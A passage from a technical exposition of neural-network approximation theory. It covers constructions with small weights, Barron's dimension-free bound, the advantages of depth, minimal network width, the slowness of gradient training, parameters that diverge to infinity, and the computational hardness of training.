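When the three terms in the brackets are added, the constant and linear parts cancel. The quadratic part, h²x²σ″(1), remains, and dividing it by h²σ″(1) gives x². The first term of the error is h²x⁴σ⁗(1)/(12σ″(1)), or about −0.113h²x⁴.

For the logistic function, σ″(1) ≈ −0.0909, so with h = 0.1 the two outer units have output weights of about −1,101 and the middle unit has an output weight of about 2,201. The network's largest error on the interval from 0 to 1 is 0.0011. The table compares this network with the logistic staircase from the one-input case, which has 20 steps and input weights of 1,000.

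| x | Target x² | Staircase, 20 units | Small weights, 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.5329 | 0.4900 | 0.5326 |
| 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.8563 | 0.9016 |
| 1.00 | 1.0000 | 0.9025 | 0.9989 |

The staircase's largest error is 0.0975, about 86 times that of the three units. A staircase needs at least 442 treads to match that accuracy, since n treads leave an error of at least 1/(2n) on this target.

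The output weights must be large, because all three hidden units have outputs between 0.71 and 0.76, and the network obtains x² by magnifying the tiny differences between them.

| h | Output weight of each outer unit | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −11 | 0.105 |
| 0.1 | −1,101 | 0.0011 |
| 0.01 | −110,062 | 0.000011 |

Each hundredfold gain in accuracy requires output weights a hundred times larger, as well as exact arithmetic. The common 32-bit number format stores a value near 0.7 with an error of up to 3 × 10⁻⁸. With h = 0.01, these rounding errors alone can change the output by about 0.01.

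No network with three logistic units equals x² exactly on the interval. Both functions are analytic, so if they agreed on the interval, they would agree on the whole real line, which is impossible because the network is bounded and x² is not. The network can only get closer to x² as its weights grow without limit, as in the earlier two-unit approximation of the sigmoid's slope.

The method extends to every power of x. With k + 1 units, a similar combination approximates xᵏσ⁽ᵏ⁾(b), where σ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative and b the common bias, so it gives xᵏ as long as σ⁽ᵏ⁾(b) is not zero. For the logistic function, a bias of 0 does not work for x², because σ″(0) = 0. Pinkus cites a classical result that every infinitely differentiable function other than a polynomial has a point where none of its derivatives is zero. With that point as the bias, k + 1 units can approximate any polynomial of degree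 k as closely as desired. By Weierstrass's theorem, polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval as closely as desired, which proves universality for one input.

Ridge functions extend the result to several inputs. For the product xy, the constants cancel and four logistic units remain:

[σ(1 + h(x + y)) + σ(1 − h(x + y)) − σ(1 + h(x − y)) − σ(1 − h(x − y))] / (4h²σ″(1)).

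With h = 0.1 the largest error on the unit square is 0.0045, at the corner (1, 1), and the output weights are ±275.

Since the construction works for arbitrarily small h, large input weights are unnecessary. Logistic networks remain universal even if every input weight is below 0.001 in absolute value and every bias lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Pinkus warns against taking this as advice to restrict weights in practice. He also proves that, for networks with one input and any continuous, bounded, nondecreasing and nonconstant σ, all the input weights can equal 1. The network is then a weighted sum of shifted copies of σ, with no need to make σ steeper.

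### Corners and jumps

The Taylor argument needs a smooth σ, which excludes the ReLU with its corner at 0. Leshno and colleagues deal with this by averaging σ over small shifts. The smoothed function

s(t) = ∫ σ(t − y) φ(y) dy,

where φ is a smooth bump that is zero outside a bounded interval, has derivatives of every order. A finite sum Σ σ(t − y_i) φ(y_i) Δy approximates this integral, and each term of the sum is a hidden unit with its own bias. Anything that networks of s can approximate, networks of σ can approximate as well.

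A rough version of this averages the ReLU over shifts between −½ and ½ with equal weight. The result is 0 for t ≤ −½, (t + ½)²/2 for −½ ≤ t ≤ ½, and t for t ≥ ½, so a parabola replaces the corner.

Suppose that networks of σ could not approximate some power tᵏ. Then networks of any smoothed version s could not either, and by the Taylor argument the k-th derivative of every s would be zero everywhere, so every s would be a polynomial of degree less than k. As the bump φ gets narrower, s tends to σ, so σ would be a polynomial too.

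An activation function σ with a jump also produces steps, but with small weights. Leshno and colleagues observe that if σ jumps at 0, then σ(wx) tends to a step as w shrinks to zero, because wx gets close to the jump for every input x. For example, the fractional part of t rises from 0 to 1 between consecutive whole numbers and then drops back to 0. If σ is this function and w = 0.01, then for x between −1 and 1 the unit outputs 1 + 0.01x when x is negative and 0.01x otherwise, which is within 0.01 of a step from 1 down to 0.

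### More than one hidden layer

Polynomial activation functions other than straight lines also work if the number of hidden layers is unlimited. With z² units, the first layer can compute x², the second can compute x⁴, and each further layer doubles the highest possible degree. The network can also multiply, because xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4, and it can pass an input unchanged to the next layer, because x = [(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²]/4. With enough layers, z² networks can therefore compute every polynomial exactly and approximate every continuous function on a compact set. No fixed number of layers is enough, because L layers of z² units can't produce a polynomial of degree above 2ᴸ.

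A network whose activation functions are all affine, meaning of the form at + c, computes only an affine function, no matter how deep it is. Every other continuous activation function of one variable works if the depth is unlimited.

Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, prove the corresponding statement for a wider class of networks. Their activation functions may take several variables, as attention and layer normalization do in the transformers behind current language models. Networks built from a family of such functions can approximate every continuous function on the unit cube, for any number of inputs, if and only if the family contains at least one non-affine function.

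Their theorem assumes that units in the same layer can apply different functions from the available collection, and that these functions are all definable in an o-minimal structure, a system of sets in which every definable subset of the line consists of finitely many points and intervals. The logistic function, the ReLU and the exponential qualify. The sine on the whole line does not, because its zeros are infinitely many separate points. Kratsios and colleagues also exclude a logistic sigmoid with a small added bump that vanishes on a Cantor set, a set with infinitely many gaps. Both excluded functions are continuous and not polynomials, so by the 1993 criterion they are universal with a single hidden layer.

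## How many hidden units it takes

The 1993 criterion determines which activation functions work, but not how many hidden units the network needs. Cybenko ended his paper by asking how many are needed and which properties of the target function determine the number. He suspected that the number would usually be astronomical because of the curse of dimensionality.

### The curse of dimensionality

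The curse of dimensionality is the exponential growth of a problem with the number of inputs, written d in this section. A lookup table that divides each input into k equal parts has kᵈ cells. With k = 10 the numbers are:

| Inputs d | Cells |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 784 | 10⁷⁸⁴ |

A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels gives a network 784 inputs. Even a table that only distinguishes dark pixels from light ones has 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶, and networks built cell by cell from such a table are similarly large. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a ReLU network with two hidden layers that needs on the order of (1/δ)ᵈ units for cells of side δ.

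Some particular targets may allow something much better than a table, as the sixty units for xy showed, but nothing does much better for all targets of moderate slope at once. A counting argument proves this for the functions on the d-dimensional unit cube whose value never changes by more than the largest change in any single input. A table with ten parts per input, storing the value at the middle of each cell, approximates all of them to within 0.05. Some of these functions consist of a pyramid in every cell, with value 0 at the cell's edge and either 0.05 or −0.05 at its centre. There are 2^(10ᵈ) ways to choose the signs, and any two of the resulting functions differ by 0.1 at some centre. No network can be closer than 0.05 to two of them, so approximating each one with an error below 0.05 requires a different network. Telling that many networks apart takes at least 10ᵈ bits.

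With ten inputs this means 10 billion bits. If every parameter is a 32-bit number, some of these targets need at least 312 million parameters, or 26 million hidden units in a single layer. The argument is a simple case of a classical estimate by Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov, and it applies to every kind of network. Smaller networks are possible only if the targets come from a more restricted class or the parameters hold more bits.

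### Barron's bound

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found a class of targets for which the number of units does not grow exponentially through the rate. Suppose the target is a sum of waves,

f(x) = ∫ f̂(ω) e^(iω·x) dω,

where the vector ω gives the direction and frequency of a wave and |f̂(ω)| its strength. The Barron norm of f is

C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω,

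which adds up the strengths after multiplying each by the frequency |ω|, the length of ω. The function cos(10x₁) has C = 10, and cos(20x₁) has C = 20.

Barron's theorem holds for every bounded sigmoidal σ and every probability distribution of inputs on a ball of radius r around the origin. For every N there is a network with N hidden units and an added constant whose mean squared error is at most

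4r²C²/N.

With r = 1 and C = 10, a mean squared error of 0.01 takes 4 × 100/0.01 = 40,000 units. The root mean square error is then 0.1. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 4 million units, because the number of units needed is inversely proportional to the square of the root mean square error.

The proof writes the target as an average of steps and then takes a random sample of them. First, f(x) − f(0) is an average of waves in which frequency ω has probability |ω||f̂(ω)|/C. To keep the total right, each wave appears in the form

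(C/|ω|) [cos(ω·x + θ) − cos θ],

with its own phase θ. Its slope is therefore at most C, however high its frequency.

Each wave varies in only one direction, and the ball is 2r wide in that direction. A fine staircase approximates the wave with jumps whose sizes add up to at most 2rC. Such a staircase is an average of single steps of height 2rC or −2rC, so f(x) − f(0) is also an average of such steps, or a limit of such averages.

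Suppose we draw N of the steps at random and take their mean as the network. At any input, each step contributes 0, 2rC or −2rC, and the expected value is correct. The expected squared error therefore equals the variance of the mean, which is at most (2rC)²/N. This bound holds at every input, so it also holds on average over the inputs. At least one set of N steps has an error no larger than the average over the random draws, and that set gives the network in the theorem. Replacing the steps with steep enough sigmoids changes the error as little as desired.

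In the example the steps have height ±20, so each of the 40,000 hidden units has an output weight of ±0.0005. The mean of the 40,000 steps has a standard deviation of at most 20/√40,000 = 0.1. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country.

Barron tightened the constant in a note added in proof. If σ takes values between 0 and 1, subtracting ½ from every unit changes only the network's added constant but halves the largest value a unit can contribute. The bound becomes r²C²/N, and the example needs 10,000 units instead of 40,000. He also showed that logistic units are steep enough to keep the 1/N rate if their input weights grow like √N ln N, which means weights of about 2,100 for 40,000 units.

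The bound limits the mean squared error, not the largest error.

### Where the number of inputs hides

The rate does not depend on the number of inputs, so doubling N halves the bound whether there are 2 inputs or 784. Older methods such as polynomials, Fourier series and lookup tables fix a list of functions in advance and adjust only their weights. Barron proved that for every list of N fixed functions, the mean squared error in approximating some target with a given C is at least of order N^(−2/d) on the unit cube, where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving that bound takes 32 times as many functions.

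His proof uses 2N waves, each scaled to length 1 and perpendicular to the others, so the product of any two averages to zero. The squared lengths of their projections onto the space spanned by N fixed functions add up to at most N. At least one wave therefore has a projection of squared length at most ½, and its squared distance from every linear combination of the N functions is at least ½. The number of waves of moderate frequency grows exponentially with the dimension, and the fixed functions would have to cover nearly all of them. A hidden unit's weights, by contrast, are adjustable, so training can in principle align the unit with whichever wave the target contains.

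The dimension can return through r and C. The smallest ball around the unit cube has radius √d/2, so 4r² equals d. As for C, Barron gives examples in both directions:

- The bell-shaped function e^(−|x|²/2) has C ≤ √d. With 100 inputs C is at most 10, as in the example above.
- A function that varies in one direction has the same C whatever the number of inputs.
- For functions that depend only on the distance |x|, C typically grows exponentially with d. The bell-shaped function is an exception.
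- If a function has continuous derivatives up to order d/2 + 2 (rounded down), then C is finite on every bounded region, but it can still be exponentially large.

If C is exponentially large, so is the width the bound requires. Barron argued that C should often be moderate in science and engineering, because people build functions there by adding, multiplying and composing simpler ones, and he showed how C behaves under these operations. His argument is plausible but hard to check for a task such as recognizing objects in photographs, where nobody has a formula for the target.

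Parity, the extension of XOR to d inputs, shows how much the theorem can achieve and how loose its bound can be. It is 1 if an even number of the inputs equal 1, and −1 otherwise. At the corners of the unit cube this equals cos(π(x₁ + … + x_d)), a single wave with C = π√d. With r = √d/2, the bound on the mean squared error is π²d²/N. For 784 inputs, about 607 million units therefore guarantee an error of 0.01, while a table of all corners has about 10²³⁶ entries. But 784 threshold units and a constant compute parity exactly, because parity is a staircase in x₁ + … + x_d that alternately jumps down and up by 2.

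### The best possible rate

More careful sampling improves the rate a little. In *Random approximants and neural networks* (1996), Makovoz obtained a root mean square error of order N^(−1/2 − 1/(2d)) instead of N^(−1/2).

Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths*, trace the gain to stratified sampling, which draws from groups of similar steps instead of from all steps at once. A step has d adjustable numbers, d − 1 for its direction and one for its position. If the steps are divided into about N groups, each group spans a range of about N^(−1/d) in each number. Two steps whose edges lie a distance δ apart differ on a fraction of the inputs proportional to δ, so their root mean square difference is proportional to √δ. Steps in the same group therefore differ by about N^(−1/(2d)), and only these differences contribute to the sampling error.

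With one input, Makovoz's rate is 1/N, the same as for a staircase. With many inputs, the improvement almost disappears. The table below gives the factor by which the number of terms must grow to make the root mean square error ten times smaller. The last column follows from Barron's lower bound for fixed functions.

| Inputs d | Barron's rate | Makovoz's rate | Fixed functions |
|---|---|---|---|
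| 1 | 100 | 10 | at least 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 22 | at least 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 66 | at least 10¹⁰ |
| 784 | 100 | 99 | at least 10⁷⁸⁴ |

Siegel and Xu proved that Makovoz's exponent is the best possible for every d ≥ 2, which Makovoz had shown only for d = 2. Their result covers all functions that are limits of networks whose output weights have absolute values adding up to at most a fixed bound. The output weights of the approximating networks must also obey a fixed bound. According to *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks* (2021), limiting only the largest output weight instead of the sum does not improve the exponent, and neither does using another sigmoidal function whose total movement up and down is finite.

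This class is larger than Barron's, so slightly faster rates remain possible for his targets. Barron reports that even for these, the worst-case squared error cannot shrink faster than N^(−1−2/d), which for 784 inputs is again almost exactly 1/N.

### What depth saves

A second hidden layer made it easy to build towers. For some functions, further layers reduce the number of units exponentially. Matus Telgarsky's example starts from the tent function τ, which rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, falls back to 0 at x = 1, and is 0 elsewhere. Three ReLU units in two layers compute it:

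τ(x) = ReLU(2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)).

Applying the tent to its own output doubles the number of peaks. As x goes from 0 to ½, τ(x) goes from 0 to 1, so τ(τ(x)) runs through a whole tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, τ(x) goes back from 1 to 0, and τ(τ(x)) runs through a second one. The effect is like folding a strip of paper before cutting it. After k tents there are 2^(k−1) peaks, and the network has 3k units in 2k layers. (Mukherjee and Talukdar print 2ᵏ peaks and leave out the 4 in the formula.)

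With one hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one corner, so N units give at most N + 1 straight pieces. A composition of ten tent functions has 512 peaks of height 1, with zeros between them and at both ends. A network that approximates it with error below ½ everywhere must cross the height ½ at least 1,024 times. Each straight piece can cross that height only once, so a network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,024 pieces and therefore at least 1,023 hidden units, compared with 30 in the deep network. For twenty tent functions, it needs at least 1,048,575 units, compared with 60 in the deep network.

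Telgarsky's general theorem gives, for every k, a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate with an average error below 1/64. When k is 20, for example, 24,012 units in 16,008 layers compute a function that a million units in 20 layers cannot approximate that closely. The theorem also covers threshold units and other activation functions made of polynomial pieces, with adjusted numbers, but not the logistic sigmoid.

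The example needs exponentially many units because its target is steep. The curse of dimensionality plays no part, since there is only one input. Composing twenty tents gives a slope of 2²⁰, about a million, so changing the input by one millionth can move the output from one extreme almost to the other. By the staircase theorem, a target on the unit interval with slope at most 10 never needs more than 100 threshold units for a tolerance of 0.1, so depth cannot save exponentially many units there. Mukherjee and Talukdar suggest that vision, language and speech have a layered structure that deep networks mirror. This conjecture may well be true, but Telgarsky's theorem is not evidence for it.

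Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found a function of d inputs that a network with two hidden layers can compute with width polynomial in d, but that one hidden layer cannot approximate unless its width is exponential in d. Their function depends only on the distance from the origin, and a second layer can help greatly with functions of this type. The squared distance x₁² + … + x_d² is a sum of functions of one variable, so the first layer can approximate it with d separate staircases. With 100 inputs between −1 and 1, about 100,000 threshold units bring the sum to within 0.1. The second layer then only has to apply a function of one variable to the result. A single hidden layer has to build the same round shape from steps with straight edges, and for such functions Barron's C is typically exponential in d.

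Eldan and Shamir's result compares networks with one hidden layer to networks with two, so it does not explain why practitioners use dozens. It also concerns a function they constructed for the proof. Applying the result to a practical task would require showing that the task's target function resembles theirs, and the theorem gives no way to do that.

Depth does not remove the curse of dimensionality for targets known only to have moderate slope, because the counting argument applies to deep networks too. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* compares the known constructions for a tolerance ε. Shallow ReLU networks usually have about ε^(−d) parameters of a few bits each. Very deep ones can use as few as about ε^(−d/2) parameters, but each needs about ε^(−d/2) bits. For ten inputs and a tolerance of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the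 shallow network has 10 billion parameters of a few bits each, and the deep one has 100,000 parameters of 100,000 bits each.

### Networks of fixed size

In all these constructions the network grows as the tolerance shrinks. A single hidden layer of fixed width is not universal for two or more inputs. For example, a network with two inputs and one hidden unit is constant along a line through the centre of the unit square. If the target is 1 at the centre and 0 on the boundary, the network's error is at least ½ somewhere on that line.

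For any N given directions, there are 2ᴺ points with alternating plus and minus signs such that the signed sum of the values of any N ridge functions in those directions is zero, just as it is for g(x) + k(y) at the four corners of a rectangle. The harder part of the proof is finding a single target function for which every choice of directions fails.

A network with narrow layers can still be universal if its depth is unlimited. Ismailov (2026), in *Universal Approximation Theorem for Input-Connected Multilayer Perceptrons*, cites a theorem of Boris Hanin and Mark Sellke that ReLU networks with d inputs and arbitrary depth are universal exactly when every hidden layer has at least d + 1 units. With one input, a network can produce the tent if it has two units per layer, but not if it has only one. With one unit, each layer preserves or reverses the order of its inputs, except that it may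 give some of them the same value, so the output can never rise and then fall.

With one input there is only one direction, so the obstacle to a single hidden layer of fixed width does not apply. Namig Guliyev and Vugar Ismailov constructed an activation function with which a single hidden unit can approximate every continuous function on the unit interval.

In a simple version of the idea, the polynomials with rational coefficients are listed as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. The activation function σ(t) equals pₙ(t − 2n) for t between 2n and 2n + 1, and straight lines connect these stretches. The hidden unit σ(x + 2n) then equals pₙ(x) for all x from 0 to 1. For any continuous target on this interval, some polynomial in the list is as close as desired, by Weierstrass's theorem, so one unit with input weight 1 and a suitable bias is enough.

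The activation function already contains a list of all the approximations, and the bias selects one of them, so some targets need an enormous bias. With 100 cells on the unit interval, the pyramid construction gives 2¹⁰⁰ functions that each need a different polynomial to keep the error below 0.005. At least one of these polynomials is at position 2¹⁰⁰ or later in the list, which requires a bias above 10³⁰.

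### The least number of units, and the bits they need

*Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) proves that the minimum number of hidden units needed for universal approximation with d inputs is exactly d + 1 for every d ≥ 2, at any depth and for any locally integrable activation function (one with a finite integral on every bounded interval). Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus had already shown that some smooth sigmoidal function makes a two-hidden-layer network of fixed size universal, but the minimum was unknown.

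The first hidden layer needs at least d units. With fewer, there is a direction in which none of their outputs change, so the network is constant along a line through the centre of the cube. This line reaches the boundary, so the network cannot approximate a function that is 1 at the centre and 0 on the boundary. A single hidden layer of any fixed width is not universal either, so at least one more unit is needed in a later layer.

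The construction that achieves d + 1 is a lookup table packed into one number. Suppose there are two inputs, the target is xy, and the table divides each input into thirds. The two units of the first hidden layer round 3x and 3y down to whole numbers i and j between 0 and 3, where 3 occurs only at the edge. The network combines them into the address i + 4j, which numbers the cells from 0 to 15. The single unit of the second hidden layer has the whole table in its bias, as the digits of

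0000 0123 0246 0369,

and returns the digit at the given address, counting from 0 on the left. The output weight 1/9 turns the digit into an approximate product. For x = 0.62 and y = 0.47, i = 1 and j = 1, the address is 5, the digit is 1, and the output is 0.111, while the true product is 0.291. A finer grid makes the error as small as desired without adding a unit. It only makes the stored number longer.

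The activation function that reads out a digit is unusual. For negative t it rounds t down, and for positive t its graph lists, block after block, the digits of every whole number in every base. The bias picks the block. A less unusual function does the same job with d + 3 units in three hidden layers. It equals 2ᵗ − 1 for negative t and rounds t down otherwise, and the network extracts digits by ordinary arithmetic. To find the tens digit of 5,283, for example, the network rounds 528.3 down to 528 and 52.83 down to 52, then computes 528 − 10 × 52 = 8.

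The counting argument gives a minimum length for the stored number. With ten inputs and an error below 0.05, some of the functions of moderate slope from the beginning of this section require at least 10 billion bits, however one distributes them. The construction uses eleven hidden units and puts nearly all of these bits into one integer, which would have about three billion decimal digits.

In general, the number of bits must grow like ε^(−d) as the tolerance ε shrinks. A second version of the construction achieves this order by storing the differences between the rounded values in neighbouring cells. These values are never more than two rounding levels apart, so each difference takes a single base-5 digit. Smoother targets need fewer bits in principle, but neither version takes advantage of the smoothness.

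With two inputs and three hidden units, no continuous activation function gives uniform approximation to arbitrary accuracy. Networks of fixed size with a sufficiently regular continuous activation function also need very large parameters, even to make only the average error small. For targets of moderate slope with d inputs, the logarithm of the largest parameter must grow at least like ε^(−d), where ε is the average error.

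The paper tests the formulas by evaluating the networks on six functions of two or three inputs, with stored integers of up to about 10 million bits. At roughly 3,000 test points per function, every error was below the tolerance. The calculations needed exact arithmetic because an ordinary double-precision number has only 53 significant bits.

Rounding the stored integer erases part of the function. In the small example, a computer that kept only the first eight digits of 0000012302460369 would lose every cell with y ≥ ⅔. Gradient descent would also work poorly, because the table-reading activation function is flat between its jumps and neighbouring integers can encode very different targets.

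## Whether training finds the approximating network

Gradient descent cannot find the table-reading networks of the previous section, but those networks use artificial activation functions. With ordinary logistic units, too, a function that a network can represent is not necessarily one it can learn. Yarotsky points out in *Learnability of high-dimensional targets by two-parameter models and gradient flow* that the universality proofs do not guarantee that gradient descent can learn the parameters.

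### Steep units learn slowly

The staircase construction needs steep units at the right positions. Suppose that the position is already known. The target is a step at x = 0, the inputs are spread evenly from −½ to ½, and the network is a single logistic unit σ(wx) whose only parameter is w. For w of 10 or more, its mean squared error is almost exactly

L(w) = 2 ∫ du/(1 + e^(wu))² = (2 ln 2 − 1)/w ≈ 0.386/w, with the integral over all u > 0.

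A larger w always reduces this loss, so training moves in the right direction. To see how fast, consider gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weight then changes at the rate dw/dt = −L′(w) = 0.386/w². Multiplying by 3w² shows that w³ grows at the constant rate 1.159, so w grows only as the cube root of time. Starting from w = 10:

| w | Loss | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
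| 10 | 0.0386 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.00386 | 862,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.000386 | 863 million |

One step of gradient descent with step size ε covers ε units of time, so with ε = 0.1 the weight reaches 1,000 after about 8.6 billion steps. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. With a typical step size of 0.001, it would bring the weight to 1,000 in about a million steps.

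Finding the right position is harder still for a unit that is already steep. Suppose the samples are the inputs 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The target jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.505, but the unit's step is at 0.305, so its output is wrong at the twenty samples from 0.31 to 0.50. The derivative of the total squared error with respect to the bias b is

∂E/∂b = Σ 2 (output − target) σ′(wx + b), summed over the samples.

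| w | ∂E/∂b | Shift of the step after one update of b with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.6 | 0.076 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.0000013 |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻²² | none in practice |

At w = 1,000 the unit's window is narrower than the gap between samples, so it can contain at most one sample, and here it contains none. The errors at the twenty samples are almost 1, but the formula multiplies each by the slope σ′, which is 0.007 at the nearest sample and below 10⁻⁶ at the others. Training can quickly move a gentle unit into position, but it then has to make the unit steep, which is the slow process in the first table.

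### Optima at infinity

The loss 0.386/w is positive for every w and tends to zero as w grows, so no w minimizes it. The same can happen with a whole network. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) proves that, for every activation function in practical use, networks of a fixed size can come arbitrarily close in average error to some functions that no network of that size computes. Some targets therefore have no best approximation, and the parameters must grow without limit as the error approaches its lower bound. If they stayed bounded, some sequence of them would converge, and by continuity the network with the limiting values would attain the lower bound.

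According to *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020), Girosi and Poggio proved in 1990 that sigmoid networks of fixed size lack best approximations for some targets. Threshold networks always have one, since their units are already infinitely steep. *Best k-layer neural network approximations* (2019) constructs a sample of only six points for which a ReLU network with one hidden layer has no best fit.

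The three-unit logistic network for x² also behaves this way. If its outer output weights have size A, its mean squared error on the interval from 0 to 1 is about 0.17/A². Making these weights ten times larger divides the error by 100 but the slope of the error by 1,000, so training along this path slows quickly.

Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found that training from random starting points often enters such paths. In one of their channels, the input weights of two hidden units approach each other while their output weights grow with opposite signs. Let u be the common weighted input of the two units and v a second weighted sum of the inputs. Then

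[σ(u + εv) − σ(u − εv)]/(2ε) → v σ′(u) as ε → 0,

so the pair approaches a function that two units with finite weights cannot compute. The output weights grow like 1/ε, and the loss differs from its limit by a multiple of ε².

In their smallest example, the network has two units without biases, and the target is the sum of two steeper sigmoids whose steps lie on either side of zero. The best solution lies at the end of a channel. Stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on random batches of examples) and Adam both reached the entrance but soon got stuck. The loss is almost flat along the channel, but the curvature across it grows like 1/ε² as ε shrinks. Gradient descent with step size η overshoots in any direction where the curvature exceeds 2/η, so it cannot reduce ε much below a value proportional to √η. Making ε ten times smaller requires steps a hundred times smaller.

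Training that ends in a channel hasn't necessarily failed. In Martinelli and colleagues' larger experiments, the losses in channels were similar to those at ordinary minima. An observer who doesn't inspect the weights would mistake the end of such a run for a flat minimum with finite parameters.

### Training that succeeds while the weights diverge

Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025), in *SAD Neural Networks*, prove that under gradient flow, either the parameters converge to a point where all derivatives of the loss are zero, or they grow without limit while the loss tends to a finite value. The result covers fully connected networks of any depth with the logistic function, the hyperbolic tangent and several smooth relatives of the ReLU. The data may be a finite sample or a sufficiently regular distribution on a bounded region.

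The proof relies on o-minimality, the tameness condition that Kratsios and colleagues also use. This condition implies that the loss can converge to only finitely many values, so there is a gap between the lowest possible loss and the next value at which training could end. Once the loss falls into this gap, it must converge to the lowest value.

Their main application is to polynomial targets of degree 2 or more. On a large enough sample, no network with one of their smooth activation functions fits such a polynomial exactly, because the polynomial outgrows the network's output for large inputs. A network of fixed size can still come arbitrarily close. For a target with m inputs, one output and degree n, it can do so if one hidden layer has C(n + m, m) − m units and the other hidden layers are not too narrow. Here C(n + m, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n + m. The formula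 gives two units for x² and four for xy. These are the logistic networks from the section on activation functions, if an output bias supplies the constant for x².

It follows that once the loss is small enough, gradient flow brings it to zero and the weights to infinity. The theorem doesn't specify how small is enough or show that training from a random start gets there. It also doesn't cover gradient descent with finite steps, or the ReLU, for which minima exist when the target is a polynomial. Adding a penalty on large weights, as many practitioners do, guarantees that a minimum exists and so prevents the divergence.

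Kranz and colleagues tested the prediction on polynomials with one, two and four inputs, using networks with three hidden layers of 10 to 40 units each. They used five activation functions, each with twenty random initializations. The total size of the parameters grew as the mean squared error approached zero, and this did not require a specially good starting point. The parameters also grew when they trained networks to solve two partial differential equations and to recognize handwritten digits. The digit result is weaker evidence because the loss function, cross-entropy, reaches zero only for infinitely large outputs, so a network that classifies every example correctly can always reduce the loss by scaling up its weights.

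### Worst-case hardness

A better algorithm might avoid the slow convergence of gradient descent, but hardness theorems limit what any algorithm can do. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class NP, which includes thousands of problems with no known fast algorithm. One is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula whose clauses each contain three variables.

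The classic result, by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest, is that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden threshold units and a threshold output unit can correctly classify a given list of examples (*The Mathematics of AI Winters*, 2026).

Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) proved in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* that even a single ReLU unit, max(0, w·x) without a bias, is hard to train. Given m samples with n inputs each, it is NP-hard to find the w that minimizes the average squared error, or to find one whose error is within a certain factor of the minimum. This factor grows with n and m.

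Training a single ReLU unit becomes easy if a perfect fit exists. The weights must then satisfy w·x = y for every sample with a positive target y, and w·x ≤ 0 for every sample with target 0. These conditions are linear, so linear programming finds a solution in polynomial time. With two or more ReLU units, the problem is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists.

Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, describe an algorithm by Raman Arora and colleagues that finds the best ReLU network with one hidden layer in polynomial time if the number of inputs and the width are both constant. Each unit divides the samples into those where it is active and those where its output is 0. The algorithm tries every possible division, and for each one it solves a problem with a quadratic loss and linear constraints. One unit with a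 bias has 9,902 possible divisions for 100 samples with two inputs, and about 5 × 10²³ for 1,000 samples with ten inputs. If only the number of inputs or only the width is constant, the problem is NP-hard in general.

Some hardness results depend on whether the weights can be arbitrary real numbers. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃R-Complete* (2022) shows that, with exact real numbers, optimally training ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Most researchers believe this problem is harder than those in NP. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, instead require weights that a computer can store in a reasonable number of bits. Training these networks is then NP-complete. It is in NP because one can quickly check proposed weights by evaluating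 the network.

Goel and colleagues also asked how long it takes to get within an error ε of the minimum when the weights and targets are bounded. For one ReLU unit, they gave an algorithm whose running time is exponential in 1/ε² but only polynomial in n and m. They argued that no algorithm is much faster, assuming that finding dense parts of a graph takes exponential time. For two or more units, when a perfect fit is possible, they based a similar lower bound on Gap-ETH. This is a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables.

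The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, reports OpenAI's refutation, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another. Gap-ETH is therefore false too. The assumption about graphs is also false, because one can write the graph question as a 3-SAT formula whose size is proportional to the number of vertices. Both lower bounds on the running time are therefore no longer supported. The NP-hardness results still hold, since they assume only that P and NP differ.

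NP-hardness describes the worst case. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds on every data set, including those that the proof constructs from logical puzzles. This does not show that photographs or recorded speech are hard to fit. The result also applies only to networks whose size is fixed in advance. An algorithm that cannot find the best network with two hidden units may still easily find one with 2,000 that fits the same data.

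### Learning with very few parameters

With certain unusual activation functions, networks of fixed size can approximate every continuous function. Yarotsky asked whether gradient flow could ever learn with a fixed number of parameters in this way. In his NeurIPS 2024 paper, a target is a list of d numbers, such as the values of a function at d samples, and a model maps its W parameters to such a list. The model learns a target if gradient flow starting from w = 0 brings the squared error to zero.

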